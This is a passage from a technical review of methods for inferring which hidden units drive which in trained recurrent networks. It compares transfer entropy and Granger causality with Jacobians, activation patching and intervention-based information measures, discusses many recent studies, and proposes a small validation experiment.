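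Pakman and colleagues list every hidden unit's scores and its weight to the output for one network at each difficulty, so one can compare the two. Plain mutual information with the output has an average rank correlation of 0.58 with the size of the weight. For mutual information conditioned on one other hidden unit, which is the sum of the unique and synergistic parts, the average is 0.34. Four networks of five units are far too few to conclude that conditioning makes the ranking worse, but they give no sign that it helps.

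In the network for eight clusters, the unit with the largest weight, −0.62, had the highest mutual information with the output but almost no unique information. Other units presumably carried much of the same information, so conditioning on them lowered the score of a strong link.

How a network is trained may affect how often this happens. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2022) reports that networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, resist damage much better, and connects this with redundancy. Redundancy would tend to lower conditional scores.

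Pakman and colleagues tested links between recurrent units, but in an untrained network. Three units followed a chaotic system and drove 100 others, which had random connections among themselves and none back to the three. Using the three driving units and three of the others, they recovered this one-way structure, and transfer entropy agreed with the sum of the unique and synergistic parts. Each driver connected to all 100 units with the same weight, so the test covers direction between two groups but shows little about finding individual links. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* used the same kind of network to check another directed measure. Computed from monkeys' resting activity, that measure also predicted the effects of electrical stimulation.

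### A decision network

In *Can multivariate Granger causality detect directed connectivity*, Asadpour and Wong-Lin (2024) recovered most of the connections of a small decision-making network from its activity. They used linear Granger causality conditioned on the other units rather than transfer entropy. Their abstract calls the network trained, but the paper describes no training procedure, and the network is a noisy, biologically based model from earlier work. Two of its six units gather evidence for left and right, two produce the movement, and the other two handle inhibition and uncertainty.

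The connections Asadpour and Wong-Lin found depended on how hard the decision was and whether it was correct. They ran 2,000 trials at each level of evidence, from two equal inputs to an obvious difference. The main connections appeared only in the hardest decisions, with a difference below 4%, and only with short windows of about 100 milliseconds. The score between the inhibition and uncertainty units was about 1.9 before wrong choices and below 0.5 before correct ones. To recover most of the model, they had to combine maps from correct and wrong trials, some aligned to the stimulus and some to the decision.

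This is good evidence that a link can be detected only if the network's inputs activate it. A test of hidden units should therefore include difficult inputs. However, combining maps also combines their false links. Sorting trials by outcome may add more false links, because it amounts to conditioning on a common effect of several units.

The method conditioned on every other unit but still left some false links, most of which followed indirect routes through the model. Asadpour and Wong-Lin point to the limits of the standard Granger measure. They also averaged the activity over 50 milliseconds before the analysis, which may have contributed by blurring the activity of the mediating units. They attribute the missing links to units with little activity. They do not report precision or recall, so one can't compare their result with the figures for evolved networks.

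### Where a network keeps its information

Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025), in *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, asked which hidden units carry the information that a task needs. They call these units information relays. For a set R of hidden units, the relayed information is

I_R = I( input; output; R | all other hidden units ),

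which is the information that the input, the output and R have in common and that the other units do not contain. Their search starts with every hidden unit in R and repeatedly removes the one whose loss reduces I_R least. The order of removal ranks the units from least to most important.

They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM), each with 12 recurrent units. They used two tasks and six delay settings, with 20 networks for each combination, and every network was at least 98% accurate. In one task, the network received a moving block as input and later had to output the block's size, direction and brightness.

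Hintze and colleagues checked the ranking by setting groups of units to zero. Knocking out the units that relayed one feature, such as size, harmed answers about that feature more than answers about the others. This held for both tasks and all three architectures. The transfer entropy studies lack this kind of independent check, but it confirms where information is, not which unit drives which, because two units could relay the same feature without any link between them.

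How one should measure links depends on whether information stays in the same units or moves between them. In LSTMs and GRUs, it settled into particular units within about three steps and stayed there. In plain networks, it kept moving from unit to unit when they were trained with a fixed delay, but moved less when they were trained with varying delays. If a feature passes from one group of units to another at a particular step, averaging transfer entropy over the whole run will understate the links that carried it. If each unit retains its information, its own past predicts it well, so transfer entropy from other units will be low even where the weights are large.

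### The missing comparison

A non-exhaustive search of arXiv and PubMed found no study that applies conditional transfer entropy or normalised link scores to a trained recurrent network and then checks the resulting map against the network's weights. The closest studies each do only part of this.

*Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks* (2017) computes conditional transfer entropy in a feedforward network that classifies images. The score between two distant layers is conditioned on the units in the layers between them. The scores are used to decide where to add feedback connections, so there is no existing wiring to recover. This is typical of work on artificial networks. According to the review in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy* (2024), earlier researchers mostly used transfer entropy to guide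 training, for instance by scaling the gradients. That paper itself measures transfer between whole layers.

Normalised transfer entropy scores have been compared with known wiring, but in simulated cultures of neurons that learned no task. *Role of connectivity anisotropies in the dynamics of cultured neuronal networks* (2025) takes the transfer entropy from i to j, subtracts the mean of all scores into j and out of i, and divides by their standard deviation. It accepts a link when the result is above 2. Like the directional form of CLR, this keeps the direction of the link. In a dense layer with Gaussian weights and scores proportional to the squared weight, this threshold would accept only about the strongest 5% of links. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) also compares generalised transfer entropy with the wiring of simulated neurons, and stresses that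 the density of the inferred network depends on the threshold.

Others have recovered the weights of simulated networks by fitting a model to the networks' activity. *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions* (2026), for example, compares the learned weights with the true ones.

### A small experiment that would fill the gap

The experiment needs a trained network in which some links are truly absent, because conditioning is supposed to reject those. Sixteen tanh units would be enough. Fixing all but three of the recurrent weights into each unit at zero before training leaves 48 of the 240 possible links between different units. Training sets the remaining weights, so the network learns its task but stays about as sparse as the random networks on which conditioning worked well. Ten networks with different random starts should show whether a result is consistent.

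1. Train each network on a decision task with varied inputs, including difficult ones.
2. Run it with independent noise in every unit's summed input, at several noise levels that leave its accuracy nearly unchanged. Record the inputs and all the activations for at least 10,000 steps.
3. Score all 240 links by pairwise transfer entropy, by pairwise transfer entropy normalised in each direction, and by conditional transfer entropy.
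4. Rank the links by each score and calculate the AUPR against the nonzero weights. Guessing would give about 0.20.

The greedy search scores only the sources it selects, but ranking the links requires a score for every link. Once the search has selected a set K of sources for a target, one can score each possible source by its transfer entropy to the target, conditioned on K without that source. Both the search and the scoring should also condition on the input at the next step.

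The noise level has to be chosen carefully. Simeon (2026), in *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements*, estimated the weights of small untrained tanh networks from the covariance between successive states. With 12 neurons and 900 steps, when most or all of the neurons were recorded and none received random stimulation, the error was above 4, compared with about 0.54 for guessing. Stimulation with a standard deviation of about 0.5 reduced the error to 0.03, but above 2 it rose again. A trained network may fail at its task with noise of 0.5, so the useful range could be narrow.

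A fourth score would take little work to add. Tian, Zhou and Cai (2019), in *Digital System Reconstruction by Pairwise Transfer Entropy*, recovered simulated networks of 100 nodes with 98.7% to 100% accuracy from pairwise scores alone. Their nodes fired rarely and all the links had the same strength, so directly linked pairs scored far higher than pairs linked only through other nodes. They warn that the two groups' scores may overlap when link strengths vary, as they do after training. They suggest drawing a first map from the pairwise scores and then recomputing each score conditioned on the important intermediate nodes in that map, which avoids a full greedy search.

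Two controls would help explain the result. One is the same network before training, with the same links and noise. The other is the trained network with its 48 weights shuffled among the existing links, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the network learned. If conditional transfer entropy beats the pairwise score in both controls but not in the trained network, the failure is probably due to structure that learning created, such as groups of highly correlated units. If it also fails in the shuffled network, the sizes of the trained weights may be enough to explain the failure.

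With ten networks, one score would have to beat another in at least nine for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided sign test. Detecting a smaller advantage would require more networks, which take little compute to train at this size.

The same procedure without the fixed zeros would test the harder case of a dense layer. One could compare the scores with the absolute weights, or follow *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* and count the strongest 10% of weights as the true links. Comparing the scores with the source's variance multiplied by the squared weight would also be useful.

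A larger version could use the setup in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships*, which trains ten noisy 64-unit networks on each of five decision tasks and saves the weights every 500 training steps. Comparing the inferred map with the weights at each save would show when during training the two begin to differ.

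## Measuring direct influence by intervention and by derivatives

Someone with full access to a trained network can measure influence directly instead of inferring it from a recording. They can change one activation and rerun the update, or calculate from the weights how much the next state would change. Neither method requires noise, a long recording or an estimator. Both also give finite values in deterministic networks, where conditional transfer entropy tends to be zero or infinite.

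### The Jacobian of a tanh network

For the plain update, the Jacobian entry from unit i to unit j is

J_ji(t) = ∂h_j(t+1) / ∂h_i(t) = W_ji ( 1 − h_j(t+1)² ).

The factor in brackets is the slope of the tanh. It is 1 when the target's next value is 0 and approaches 0 as the target saturates. For a link with a weight of 1.5, the derivative is 1.5 × 0.99 = 1.485 if the target's next value is 0.1, but 1.5 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.03 if that value is 0.99, so the same link is about fifty times weaker.

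All the links into one target share the same slope, so the Jacobian ranks a target's sources in the same order as the absolute weights do, at each step and on average over a run. Unlike W alone, the Jacobian also allows a fair comparison between different targets and between different moments.

A derivative describes only small changes. Suppose the target is at 0.99 and the source falls by 1. The derivative predicts that the target will fall by 0.03, but the target falls by 0.17, to 0.82. If the target is at 0.1 and the source rises by 1, the derivative predicts a rise of 1.485, which would take the target to 1.585, above its maximum of 1. The actual rise is 0.82. Rerunning the update is safer for large changes.

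### Direct and total effects

We can measure the direct effect of h_i on h_j by running two copies of the network from the same state with the same input, changing h_i(t) in one copy, and comparing h_j(t+1) between them. All the units update at once, so the change cannot reach h_j through another unit in one step, and the difference is the direct effect. If the network has process noise, both copies should receive the same random numbers.

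Letting both copies run on gives the total effect, which includes every route from i to j. For small changes, the total effect after s steps is an entry in a product of Jacobians:

J(t+s−1) … J(t+1) J(t).

For example, in a linear network let A drive B with a weight of 1, B drive C with 0.5, and A drive C with −0.4. A also keeps 0.9 of its own value at each step, and C keeps 0.3. Raising A by 1 changes C by −0.4 at the next step, which is the direct effect. One step later, C has received 0.5 through B, −0.36 from the part of the change that A kept, and −0.12 from what C kept of its own change. The total is 0.02, so anyone looking only at the total effect would conclude that A hardly affects C.

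Holding chosen units at their recorded values isolates a path. If B is held at its recorded value, the two-step effect on C is −0.48. This differs by 0.5 from the effect when B is free to change, and B mediates that difference.

In a nonlinear network, the effects of separate paths need not add up to the total effect. Suppose two paths each raise a tanh unit's summed input from 0 by 1.5. Either path alone brings the unit's output to 0.91, and both together bring it to 0.995. Blocking either path lowers the output by only 0.09, so each looks nearly irrelevant when tested by itself.

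Total effects also depend on how many time steps are counted. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes 36 trained networks based on the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. In 31 of them, activity settled on a ring of states, one for each heading. The slowest multiplier of the Jacobian, the factor by which the most persistent small displacement changes each time the trained update map is applied, was between 0.991 and 1.044. Over 50 applications, the displacement would shrink to 64% of its original size at the lower value and grow more than eightfold at the higher one, as long as it stayed small. The effect of changing one unit in such a network may therefore never fade.

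Silencing one cell type, the Δ7 neurons, destroyed the ring in 26 of those 31 networks and made all 31 worse at holding a heading. This is strong evidence that the networks need these neurons, but it doesn't show which other neurons they act on directly.

### Mediation analysis and patching

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Given two runs with different inputs, the indirect effect is the change in the first run's outcome when the input stays the same but the mediator takes its value from the second run. The direct effect is the change when the second input replaces the first but the mediator keeps its original value. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes interventions on networks in these terms,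 with components as mediators between input and output.

The usual procedure is activation patching. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form with three runs: one on the original input, one on a version without the relevant signal, and one in which a component's activation is copied from one of those runs into the other. Path patching changes the activation only in the input to one chosen receiver, while every other component gets the original value. In the tanh network, this replaces h_i(t) only inside unit j's sum. It measures the ordinary direct effect over one step, and the effect along a single chain over several steps.

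The result of an intervention depends on the substitute value. Cirillo and colleagues list three common choices: zero, the component's average, and its value on a different input. For example, a hidden unit might always stay between 0.88 and 0.92, with an average of 0.9. Setting it to zero changes it by about 0.9, which could disrupt the whole network, while setting it to its average changes it by at most 0.02.

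Their demonstration uses a network that classifies sounds. While it processed the sound of rain, they replaced the activation of its first feed-forward module with the activation from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The network's score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classification changed. Patching the second or third module alone also changed it. These are total effects on the output. They overlap because each module's output feeds the later ones, so they can't be divided into shares, and they don't show how strongly one module drives another.

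Patching every component separately takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. For each component, it multiplies the derivative of the output measure with respect to the activation by the difference in that activation between the two forward runs. It has the same weakness as the Jacobian, so in the saturated example above it would predict a change of 0.03 instead of 0.17.

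Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small part of the network that reproduces most of a behaviour. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) gives an example of such a behaviour, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about a war that began in 1517 by predicting a later year. The paper's automated method, ACDC, repeatedly removes the connections that affect the output least.

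A circuit found this way need not be unique. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for one copying task from five language models, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits did the same job with different connections, and even repeated extractions under the same conditions gave different connections. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

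They also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Silencing whole hidden units is therefore a poor way to check a map of individual links. A one-step direct effect avoids this uniqueness problem because it has exactly one value for a given state, input and size of change.

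### Circuits that change from step to step

*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* describes a 2026 framework that adapts these methods to recurrent networks. It combines windowed ablations, which disable units only for a limited span of time steps, with Jacobians calculated along the network's trajectory. A unit could be essential while the network reads its input but irrelevant while it holds the result in memory, and disabling the unit for the whole run would not show when the network needs it.

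A closely matching abstract, *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization*, describes two synthetic tasks with known mechanisms. The first uses a ring network in which a bump of activity stays still, travels or jumps. The second is to infer the hidden state of a random process, and the selected circuits matched the whole network's decoding performance. In a further test, networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units had to store a value and switch it depending on context. Recurrent excitation dominated the memory circuit, which stayed stable when the context changed, while a separate gating circuit reconfigured.

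*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* reports high precision on its synthetic tasks and greater robustness than methods that select units by correlation, but its abstract gives no figures for either. Correlation is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't show whether the framework would beat conditional transfer entropy. The ablations test which units are necessary for the task, but the links between those units come from the Jacobian.

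The framework has also been applied to anatomically constrained networks trained on mouse recordings from the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset. In these networks, VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, took part in processing unexpected stimuli, and their effects were confined to particular times. The experiments suggest that the timing of VIP activity drives the network's prediction errors. The interventions confirm this only for the model, and showing the same mechanism in mice would require a separate experiment.

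### Checking a model against the true Jacobian

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used the Jacobian to test whether models that predict neural activity also capture the influences between units that produce it. The data came from a simulated larval zebrafish whose 36 neural units control swimming in response to moving patterns. A language model wrote and revised programs to predict the units' activity in two searches, one with no information about the wiring and one with information about how the groups of units were organised and which connections existed, but not their strengths.

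To compare each program with the true circuit, they set all 36 units to the same value, calculated the Jacobian, repeated this for 11 values from 0 to 1, and averaged the results. Averaging kept saturated states from hiding a connection. They also tested total effects by activating one unit, or all of them, and following the response for 256 steps. The table gives the errors of the best program from each search.

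| Error | Without wiring | With wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predicted activity, new pattern | 0.140 | 0.0003 |
| Averaged Jacobian | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Response to activation, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The program without wiring information predicted familiar activity almost perfectly but got the influences between units wrong. In the real circuit, the middle group of units has no memory and depends entirely on the group before it, but the program predicted these units largely from their own past. Other programs without wiring information also had large errors, with a median Jacobian error of 7.58 among the 50 best, against 0.34 with wiring information.

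Transfer entropy measures prediction, so this warning applies to it too. Each middle unit is an exact function of the earlier group, so a recording of ordinary activity may not show whether the next value depends on the middle unit or the earlier group. However, the wiring information guaranteed part of the second search's success by ruling out the false connections within the middle group in advance. It is more impressive that the program recovered the signs and relative strengths of the real connections.

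### Information measured under intervention

In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed information flow, a measure of influence that uses interventions but is still expressed in bits. In its simplest version, one forces the source to take random values independent of everything else, then calculates the mutual information between the forced value and the target's next value.

In the earlier example where unit Y determines both its own next value and X's, transfer entropy from Y to X is zero because the two units always agree. Setting Y by a fair coin flip gives 1 bit of information about X's next value, while setting X the same way gives zero bits about Y's. Intervention can also distinguish exact copies, which conditional transfer entropy cannot do. If D copies A and B always equals A, setting A by a coin flip gives 1 bit about D, and setting B gives none.

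Ay attributes such failures of conditioning to what he calls a ghost channel. If X always equals Y and only Y drives the target, the probabilities of the target given X look like a mechanism from X to the target, although they come only from the correlation between X and Y. Setting Y independently of X breaks this correlation.

The result of an intervention still depends on which other units are fixed. When D is the exclusive-or of A and B, forcing A while B varies as a fair coin gives 0 bits about D, but fixing B as well gives 1 bit. Even with intervention, the measure is still infinite for noiseless links between continuous units.

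In *Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) avoid the infinity by binning. Their measure, effective information, is the mutual information between two layers when every unit in the first takes independent, uniformly random values over its range. One step of a recurrent network can be treated as such a pair, with h(t) as the first layer and h(t+1) as the second.

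For a single link into a tanh unit, effective information peaks at a weight of about 1.31 and then falls. At a weight of 10, about 74% of the source's possible values push the target beyond 0.99 or −0.99, where those source values are hard to tell apart. A link with a larger weight can therefore score lower on this measure. The curve had the same shape with 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins, but its height depended on the number of bins, so only scores with the same binning are comparable.

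They also compare the total information that the links would carry if each acted alone with the information the layer carries as a whole. The difference, called degeneracy, is the information lost when links overlap. If a target adds two fair coins, each link alone would carry 1 bit, but the sum has an entropy of only 1.5 bits, so the degeneracy is 0.5 bits. Calculating the information for a whole layer required 10 million samples even for layers of at most 25 units, and wider layers may need many more. Scores for single links take much less computation and are enough to rank the links.

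### Natural activity and forced states

Interventions can put a network into states it never visits in normal use. Suppose A and B always have equal values and D is tanh(10(A − B)). D is then always zero in normal use, yet its derivatives with respect to A and B are 10 and −10. Both links meet the definition of a direct link, but they contribute nothing to the network's activity. Effective information would rate them highly, because it sets A and B independently. The all-equal states in the zebrafish study are also artificial. They are suitable for testing whether two models follow the same rules, but not for measuring which links the fish normally uses.

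Transfer entropy has the opposite weakness, since it misses a source that never varies. For example, if a source stays at 0.9 and its weight of 3 keeps the target near 0.99, setting the source to zero would bring the target down to 0.

When a network's weights are known, a sensible compromise is to multiply the size of the derivative by the standard deviation of the source. A weight of 1.5 from a source with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves an unsaturated target by about 0.015, while a weight of 0.2 from a source with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves it by 0.1. The product accounts for how much the source varies in normal use, and unlike transfer entropy, it stays finite without added noise.

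It is also closely related to conditional transfer entropy. In the Gaussian formula given earlier, the score depends on w²v/s², where v is the source's variance once the other units are known. If the weights are known, ranking the sources of one target by conditional transfer entropy requires estimating only v. But v is zero when the other units determine the source. Using the source's full variance avoids this, but it credits every unit in a correlated group with the same movement.

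### Several stages in one step

In a plain tanh network, hidden units influence each other once per time step. Gated and stacked networks have several rounds of influence per step, which makes a single number per pair of units harder to interpret.

In an LSTM, unit j has a memory cell c_j. Let f_j be the gate that controls what the cell keeps, a_j the gate that controls what it admits, and g_j the candidate for new content. Then

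c_j(t+1) = f_j c_j(t) + a_j g_j,

and the derivative of the new cell value with respect to h_i(t) is

W^f_ji f_j (1 − f_j) c_j(t) + W^a_ji a_j (1 − a_j) g_j + W^g_ji a_j (1 − g_j²).

The release gate adds a fourth term for the unit's output. These terms can change sign during a run. For example, if the only nonzero weight is a weight of 1 to the keep gate, and that gate is at 0.5, the derivative is 0.5 when the cell holds 2 and −0.5 when it holds −2. The average over a run could therefore be zero even if the link is active at every step, so it is better to average absolute or squared derivatives.

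The meaning of "everything else held fixed" is also less clear. An LSTM's output always has the same sign as its memory cell, so changing the output from 0.5 to −0.5 while leaving the cell at 2 creates a state the network could never produce.

In a stacked network, the Jacobian over a full step adds up all the routes from one layer to the next, which makes a mediated influence look direct. The zebrafish circuit has the same problem. Its equations update the first group of units, then the middle group from the new values of the first, then the command neurons from the new values of the middle group. Changing a middle unit between steps has no effect, because the circuit recalculates it before using it. The full-step Jacobian therefore shows no link from the middle group to the command neurons, and shows one from the first group instead. Treating each stage as a separate set of variables and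 intervening between stages solves this problem.

Leaving units out of the analysis causes a similar confusion. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) proves that an average Jacobian estimated from part of a network is biased by the missing units. The recordings it analyses from the worm *C. elegans* covered 189 of 302 neurons. Analysing only one layer of a stacked network would introduce the same bias if other layers fed back into it.

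State-space models are a more extreme case. Their hidden state follows a linear update, h(t+1) = A h(t) + B x(t+1), and in many of them, including the language model Mamba, A is diagonal. The hidden units in a layer then have no direct links to each other. They interact only through the stages that mix their outputs and pass them to the next layer, so a map of links within the layer would be empty even if the model worked perfectly.

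With a fixed A, the derivative is the same in every state, so large and small interventions give the same measure of influence. In Mamba, A depends on the input, so this holds only for a given input. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* examines three interpretability methods on Mamba and a related model, RWKV: steering the output, reading predictions from intermediate layers, and recovering knowledge that a model has learned to misreport. None of these methods maps links between hidden units. This gap matters because linear recurrence is common, and *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs* notes that linear recurrent models often work surprisingly well in practice.

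### Units or directions

Whether a link exists can depend on the choice of variables. Suppose two linear units each keep 0.5 of their own value at each step and receive 0.4 of the other's. The units drive each other directly, but their sum shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step and their difference to 0.1, so there is no link between the sum and the difference. Both descriptions of this linear system are correct. In a tanh network, the individual units are a more natural choice of variables because the tanh acts on each one separately.

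The Jacobian also works for directions, which are weighted combinations of units. If u and v are two directions of length 1, then vᵀJu is the change along v at the next step per unit of a small push along u. One still has to specify what stays fixed during the push, and there is more than one reasonable choice when directions overlap.

The need to remember past inputs may force a network to store features as directions across its units. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) study recurrent networks that must remember a series of inputs in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*. Networks with more features than neurons can use superposition, which means storing the features in overlapping directions, and they extend this idea to features that compete for space over time. In such a network, one unit would carry parts of several memories, so a link between two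 units would have no single meaning.

In other recurrent networks, single units can trigger transitions between states. Torre and colleagues found such "kick neurons" and confirmed their role by intervening on them.

Most of the recent evidence comes from the hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the apparently tangled neurons of an early image model, and that most neurons are understandable. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that keeping only the most active 8% of neurons in selected blocks of a language model raised its prediction error by 2.9%. In *Language Model Circuits Are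 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features researchers extract with a separate network, and used derivatives to trace circuits through the neurons.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what each neuron adds to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is consistent, but its inputs probably differ between the two contexts. A link map averaged over both would mix the two sets of inputs, so mapping each context separately would be better.

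The case for neurons is not settled even in language models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs to stay within a 2.9% increase in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

None of this transfers directly to recurrent networks, because a feed-forward neuron is computed afresh for each word and is often nearly inactive, whereas a tanh unit that carries memory may be active at every step. Whether to use single units or directions as the variables is an empirical question, and a plain recurrent network is a convenient place to test it. One could perturb single units, then apply perturbations of the same size along directions in the hidden state, and compare how consistent the effects are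 across inputs.

A correct map of the links between units may not explain the computation. *AlgZoo* describes a recurrent network with only 432 parameters that was trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Every weight and derivative is available, yet its creators would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the network's accuracy from its mechanism as efficiently as by random sampling. Some researchers describe the computation without mapping links. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses work from the 1990s that grouped a recurrent network's hidden activity into a few discrete states and described the computation as transitions between them.
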